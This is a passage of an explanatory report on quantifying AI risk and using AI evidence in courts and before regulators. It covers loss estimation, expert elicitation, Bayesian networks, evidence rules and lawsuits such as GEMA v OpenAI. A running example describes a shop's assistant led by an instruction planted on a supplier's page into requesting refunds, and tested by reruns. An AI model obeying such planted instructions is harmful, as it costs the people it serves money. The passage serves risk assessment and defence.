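*Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, from an oil-industry publication, describes practitioners who accepted that matrices have flaws but defended them as good for communication. Bratvold, the critic they were answering, replied that managing risk is too important for simplicity to be the goal, though he saw no need for elaborate simulations either. The practitioners' defence is reasonable for a slide that shows where the problems are, but not for setting a budget by the colour of a cell. If the shop has the frequency and cost of each problem, it can rank them by multiplying the two, without a matrix.

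### Frequency multiplied by loss

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, estimates losses in money. It breaks risk down into how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency of losses depends in turn on how often someone tries and how often an attempt succeeds. For false refunds at the shop:

monthly loss = attempts a month × chance of success × loss per success

The shop doesn't know these values exactly, so it estimates between 50 and 500 attempts a month, a success rate between 0.1% and 1%, and a loss between £20 and £100 per successful attempt. The expected monthly loss therefore ranges from £1 (50 × 0.001 × £20) to £500 (500 × 0.01 × £100).

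The top of the range is 500 times the bottom, which is too wide to tell whether the £200 review is worthwhile. The table shows which information would help, by listing how far that ratio would shrink if the shop learned one input exactly.

| Input the shop learns | Range now | Ratio of highest to lowest loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a month | 50 to 500 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% to 1% | 50 |
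| Loss per success | £20 to £100 | 100 |

The number of attempts and the chance of success contribute equally, so the choice of which to measure depends on how much work each takes. Running 300 attack tests without a success would only confirm the 1% upper limit that the shop already assumes, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tests. Counting a month's attempts in the log is less work, although staff will miss the ones that look like ordinary complaints.

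If they count 60 attempts and are confident that they missed few, then under the shop's other assumptions the loss can't exceed £60 a month. The review would then cost more than the false refunds it prevents. If they count 450, the loss is between £9 and £450 a month, and more tests of the success rate become worth paying for.

The range also doesn't show which losses are likely. Analysts often estimate this by simulation. A program picks a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The result depends on how the program picks. If every value in each range is equally likely, the average loss is £91 a month, and there is a 10% chance that the true figure is above £200. If each doubling is equally likely, so that 50 to 100 attempts is as probable as 200 to 400, the average is £38 and the chance is 1.5%. The shop's ranges are the same in both cases,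 so a report that gave only the £91 average would present the result of an arbitrary choice as a finding.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the inputs are correlated. Suppose half the attempts come from amateurs, who succeed 0.1% of the time and take £20 when they do, and half come from practised fraudsters, who succeed 1.9% of the time and take £100. The average success rate is 1% and the average loss is £60. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of 60p per attempt, but the true figure is 96p because the people who succeed more often also take more. Estimating the two groups separately avoids the error.

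### Asking experts, and checking them

Some inputs can't be taken from records. Nobody at the shop has counted dishonest suppliers, so somebody has to judge how many there might be. Expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such judgements without letting the most forceful participant determine the result.

In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates.

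The last step, combining the estimates, also involves a choice. If three people estimate 40, 150 and 900 attempts a month, the ordinary average is 363, the median is 150 and the geometric mean is 175. The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimate. A report should therefore include the individual estimates and the method used to combine them.

Calibration, meaning how well experts' stated confidence matches their record, is a better check on their estimates than agreement, because experts can agree and still be wrong. The organiser asks questions with known answers and has each expert give a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Out of 20 ranges, about 18 should contain it. If only 11 do, the expert is overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tries. The organiser can then widen that expert's ranges or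 give them less weight.

Calibration isn't enough by itself, because an expert who answers "between zero and a million" every time will nearly always be right without giving a useful estimate. The test questions also have to resemble the real one. A good record of estimating last year's card fraud is some evidence of skill at estimating refund fraud, but much weaker evidence of skill at predicting what the next generation of models will do.

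### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network combines judgements and data in one model. It is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence fixes the value of one variable, analysts can use the rules of probability to update the others.

Suppose the shop's experts put the chance that some supplier's page contains a planted instruction at 2% in any month. They also judge that staff who check a sample of refunds would find an unexplained one 60% of the time if there were such an instruction, and 5% of the time if there weren't. In June, staff find one. The chance of a planted instruction becomes:

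(2% × 60%) ÷ (2% × 60% + 98% × 5%) ≈ 20%

That is enough to justify checking the suppliers' recent edits, but an innocent explanation is still four times as likely. If the experts had started at 10% instead of 2%, the answer would be 57%. With so little evidence, the result depends heavily on the starting guess, so the shop should show both results.

The non-profit SaferAI has used this approach for a much larger subject, the extra harm that criminals could do with AI's help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) proceeds as follows:

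1. The modellers choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. They estimate the risk in each scenario without AI. To do this, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems.
3. They choose indicators of what AI can do, namely results on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks.
4. Experts estimate how each part of the risk would change if a model reached a given score. One Delphi panel consists of people and another of language models.
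5. A Bayesian network combines the estimates, and repeated random sampling from it produces a distribution of harm.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes SaferAI's general method. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also covers the step from test scores to risk.

The modellers report their results as the proportional increase in expected harm over the baseline, and they identify the stages of an attack where AI helps most. Reporting a ratio is sensible because if they have overestimated the number of attacks without AI by a factor of two, the error affects both sides of the ratio and cancels out.

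Errors in the estimated effects of AI compound. Suppose the experts think AI multiplies the number of attempts by 1.5, the success rate by 1.4 and the damage by 1.2. They would then estimate that AI multiplies expected harm by about 2.5. If the true multiplier is 1.1 in each case, expected harm is multiplied by only about 1.3. The experts also have to judge how success in a hacking exercise translates into crime, which the exercises don't measure.

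Validating such a risk model is difficult because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without AI. Modellers can compare the baseline with recorded losses and test their experts' calibration. They can also publish predictions for the next AI model before its release and check them a year later. Agreement between the human panel and the language models would be weaker evidence, because the language models were trained on much of the same literature that the panel has read.

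SaferAI's risk models concern crime across the economy, so the shop can't use them to estimate how much its assistant will lose. They could still give the shop a reason to revise an input to its own estimate. For example, if better AI models make it easier to write convincing complaints, last year's count of attempts is a poor guide to next year's.

### Whether to use numbers at all

The objection to these calculations is that multiplying guesses together doesn't produce knowledge. Shostack objected to estimates of attackers' behaviour on similar grounds. Decimal places also make the scores look more exact than they are. The shop's DREAD average of 5.5 looks like a measurement, but it is the midpoint between the scores of two people who were thinking of different events. Moia and colleagues admit that their scores reflect their own interpretations and should serve as "references rather than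 exact measurements". They also note that OWASP's finer scale allows more precise estimates but leaves more room for subjective differences.

An owner who calls the risk "acceptable" without giving numbers is still guessing how many people will try and how often they will succeed. Writing "50 to 500 attempts" lets the customer service manager object that she saw 30 in one morning. The shop can also compare a numerical estimate with the £200 cost of the review, which it can't do with a rating of "medium", and can change one input when new evidence arrives without starting again.

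The objection is much stronger against scores than against ranges. A score of 4.3 has no unit, so no future event could prove it wrong. The estimate of £1 to £500 a month would be wrong if the shop lost £2,000 in June and a similar amount in July. The width of the range also shows how little the shop knows, provided that the owner is given the full range and not just its midpoint.

Some decisions don't need an estimate. If a developer can add the missing date comparison to the order check in an hour, the shop should do that before anyone spends an afternoon estimating what its absence might cost.

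## Assessments as evidence before courts and regulators

Judges and regulators will both ask how the assessors know what they claim. A judge has to decide between two parties who each have a reason to attack the other's evidence, and a regulator has to decide whether a company's account of its own risks is good enough. The shop's owner, by contrast, can act on a rough range and change the decision next month.

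### What a court asks of technical evidence

Courts generally consider whether evidence bears on a disputed fact, whether it is what the party offering it says it is, whether a reliable method produced it, and how often that method is wrong. US federal law sets out these requirements in unusual detail.

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet, because the evidence only has to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Authenticity also has a low threshold. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs enough proof for a reasonable person to find the item genuine.

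Expert testimony faces a stricter test under Rule 702. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges factors to consider: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

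Murtuza argues that his procedure for recovering prompts from a computer fits these factors because other examiners can repeat it. But he worked on clean installations, so his results show what each program leaves behind, not how often an examiner would misread a machine that someone had used for years.

Suppose the shop had kept its log of 3 March, found a planted instruction in it, and sued the supplier in a US federal court. Its main evidence would be the rerun test, in which the model requested a refund in 14 of 20 runs with the instruction and in 1 of 20 without it.

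| Requirement | What the shop would offer | What the supplier would say |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The instruction made a refund request much more likely | The money went out because the shop's own order check ignored dates |
| Authenticity | A hash of the log, a chain of custody and the page's edit history | The shop held the only copy of the log |
| Reliable method | The same input with and without the instruction, in equal numbers of runs | The provider may have changed the model since March |
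| Error rate | One refund request in 20 runs without the instruction | That is the assistant's error rate, not the test's |

The supplier's last point is a good one. A drug test's error rate is how often the test is wrong, whereas a chatbot's failure rate is the test's result. An attack success rate of 30% therefore doesn't measure how often the testing procedure is wrong. To measure that, the shop could make 50 harmless edits to the page and run the whole procedure on each. If the procedure wrongly identified two of them as causes of refunds, its false-alarm rate would be 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%.

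### Rule 707 and tests of a chatbot

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on an AI tool, but it does not clearly cover AI output presented in court without an expert. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin says, for example, that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

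The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the original wording. If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a witness, the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements. The output of basic scientific instruments was exempt.

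The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for public comment, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's chair reports that most commentators considered "machine-generated" too broad, and that they disagreed over whether a party should always have to produce an expert (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study a new draft instead of advancing the rule. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

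The new draft would need another round of public comment. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that specialists who discussed it on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). In late 2026, Rule 707 is therefore a stalled draft with no binding force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

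If a court did apply draft Rule 707 to a chatbot, the outcome would depend on what the output was offered to prove. For example, an employee of the shop might produce a transcript to show that the assistant told a customer she had 60 days to return a lamp. This use of the transcript doesn't depend on the assistant's statement being true. Someone who overheard the conversation could report it without being an expert, so Rule 707 would not apply. The shop would need to show only that the transcript was relevant and genuine and that no other evidence rule excluded it.

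If a specialist testifies about a series of attack tests, Rule 702 applies to the testimony and to any language model that graded the replies. Rule 707 would matter if the employee, with no expert, offered a language model's conclusion that the planted instruction had caused the refund, because a human witness would need expertise to give that opinion. It is less clear whether Rule 707 would cover a count of replies containing the words "60 days", because anyone could have made that count by hand.

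The draft's explanatory note has no legal force, but it gives testers a useful checklist. Under the note, a court should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output. It should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have difficulty answering several of these questions.

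The note also distinguishes authenticity from reliability. A certificate can establish that a printout came from a computer, but Furman points out that the other side can still argue that the information on it is wrong. Another federal provision, Rule 901(b)(9), makes this distinction less clear by letting a party authenticate an item with evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what would follow if the judiciary repealed the rule.

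Transcripts can also be forged. The committee has a working draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. A party alleging fabrication would first have to present some evidence of it. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not help against a customer who altered a screenshot by hand. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, so the committee may decide that courts don't need the rule yet.

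### Song lyrics in Munich

In Munich, where these US rules did not apply, judges hear civil cases without a jury and weigh the evidence themselves. GEMA, the German society that manages the rights of composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI there over lyrics by nine well-known authors. Its evidence came from prompts such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" ChatGPT answered with large parts of the lyrics almost word for word, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics.

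OpenAI answered that its models store statistical patterns rather than texts, and that GEMA had to identify the specific parts stored in the model. It also argued that a model produces only probabilities, so the output text depends on the user's prompt and random sampling (BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*).

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's outputs and concluded that the matches were too long and complex to be coincidence. ChatGPT had generated some lines that were not in the originals, but mostly at the beginning or end, and the songs remained recognisable.

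A rough calculation supports the court's view that the matches were not a coincidence. If a model that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly 80% of the time, a generous assumption, its chance of getting 200 words in a row right would be about 4 in 10²⁰. Random sampling makes an accidental match less likely, so OpenAI's point about randomness does little to explain the outputs.

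A match still doesn't show where a text came from, because a chatbot with web search could have copied the lyrics from a website. A tester would have to rule that out. The Munich dispute was simpler because both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.

The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had selected the training data and operated the models (Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*). It upheld the claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a claim that attributing altered lyrics to their authors had violated the authors' personality rights, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court also found that an exception for text and data mining covered copying to prepare training material but not memorisation in the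 model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

OpenAI appealed, saying the judgment rests on a misunderstanding of how AI models work (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, April 2026). The case is pending at the Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In July 2026 the Munich court also ordered the AI music company Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma*, 2026).

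Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect evidence to be hardest to get admitted where the investigator has the least access. GEMA's success is a partial counterexample, because GEMA relied on outputs without having to point to anything in the model's weights. It only had to show that the reproduction could happen and rule out chance as the cause. An outsider who has to distinguish between a planted instruction, a changed model and an ordinary error is in a much weaker position.

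### Watermarks in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some generated pictures contained distorted Getty watermarks, and Getty's evidence included pictures it had generated for the case. Stability objected that Getty had contrived its prompts, for example by copying captions from its own website, and that ordinary users would not write such prompts.

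The objection mattered more than it would have in Munich. Trade mark law protects against use of a mark in the course of trade, so Getty had to connect the watermarks with real users in the UK. In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that some watermarks generated by early versions of the model infringed Getty's trade marks. She rejected the claim for later versions because there was no evidence that a UK user had generated a watermark with them. She described her findings of infringement as historic and extremely limited in scope.

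Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy. The judge disagreed because the model did not store Getty's photographs, but in December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two courts were applying different laws to different evidence when they appeared to disagree about whether a model can contain a copy of a work. The Munich court had long passages of particular songs as evidence, whereas a watermark shows that a model has learned what watermarked pictures look like, but not that it can reproduce any one photograph.

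### Twenty million conversations in New York

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint came with 100 examples in which GPT-4 received part of a *Times* article and continued it almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had used deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms of use.

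Even if OpenAI was right about the prompting, the examples would still show that the model could reproduce the articles, though not how often ordinary readers used ChatGPT in place of the newspaper. In spring 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to continue. At that stage a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he did not have to settle the argument about prompting.

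The *Times* also wanted OpenAI's records of real conversations. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI later offered a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that producing them all would invade users' privacy.

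In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She considered even conversations without *Times* material relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

Wang's decision was better statistically, because a set of search results would give the *Times* a count of failures selected by OpenAI, but no reliable rate. If 400 of the 20 million conversations contained a long passage from an article, the rate would be 20 per million, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 22. If a thorough search found none, the upper limit would be 0.15 per million. Either result would apply only to the period and the kinds of account from which OpenAI drew the sample. The rate would also depend on how long a copied passage had to be to count.

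### Testers' own prompts

Opponents can ask for a tester's failed attempts as well as the successful ones. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a US magistrate judge ordered the disclosure of an expert's AI prompts because they were part of her method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026).

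The same article describes an engineer who testified as an expert for 3M and produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition. In one prompt, he asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault, but the verdict does not show how much the chat history contributed.

Both experts used AI to prepare their evidence, but the reasoning about method could also apply to people who test a chatbot. A tester who saved only the prompts that worked would find it hard to answer an accusation like OpenAI's. If the record contains every attempt, the other side can calculate how often the prompts worked.

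### A regulator reads a risk assessment

In the UK, a company must assess the risks to people's data before it begins any processing likely to put those people at high risk. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, made such an assessment before it launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, in 2023.

In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap after provisionally finding that the company's assessment of My AI did not adequately consider the risks of generative AI, particularly to children. The ICO regarded the assessment as especially important because the technology was new and Snapchat's users included children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have required Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had made an adequate assessment.

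Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a final notice. The ICO accepted that Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had appropriate safeguards in place.

The decision concerned Snap's compliance with data protection law. It did not establish how often My AI gave a child harmful advice, and the original notice did not establish that any child had come to harm. By contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT produced transcripts of harmful answers but gave no view of OpenAI's internal assessment. A regulator with both kinds of evidence could check whether the risks listed in a company's assessment included the failures that testers found.

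### Records that the law requires

A company that expects to defend its system has a reason to keep records, and the EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping for "high-risk" systems. The Act defines the "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A business like the shop could be a provider even if another company runs the underlying model.

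| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system records events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and trace how it worked |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months; report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
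| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days and sooner in the gravest cases, and investigate them |

Article 73 also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that quickly changes the system prompt after an accident, even to prevent another one, could therefore break the law if it has not yet informed them.

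The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

A shop's support assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but it probably would if the business adapted it to screen job applicants in the EU. A 30-day log would then be too short. Six months of logs would also have included the refund of 3 March that the bank asked about.

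Retaining logs helps only if they contain the relevant evidence. Article 12 does not explicitly require a log to record every passage that a model receives, so two businesses could both claim to comply while only one could reconstruct a planted instruction. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act also does not define version attestation, so a compliant log may not prove which model version was running.

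### What a compliant file proves

Suppose the shop has a data protection assessment, a threat model, six months of logs and a signed report for every serious incident. If the documents are genuine, they prove that the shop carried out certain steps by certain dates. They also commit the shop to statements that others can check. If the shop wrote that staff review every supplier's edit before publication, an investigator can compare the edit history with the review records.

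The file does not prove that the assistant rarely fails or that the safeguards work. The record of reviews would look the same if staff approved every edit without reading it. If there are no incident reports, it could be because nothing went wrong, nobody noticed, or staff did not consider the events serious. Planting known failures in a test copy would help an auditor distinguish between these explanations.

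Missing documents are equally weak evidence of harm. A business can break a record-keeping rule while running a safe assistant, though it will then struggle to prove that the assistant is safe.

A good file can also be used against its owner. If the threat model had, in January, listed refunds outside the returns period as a risk, and the order check still ignored dates in March, the threat model would be strong evidence that the shop knew about the weakness and left it in place.
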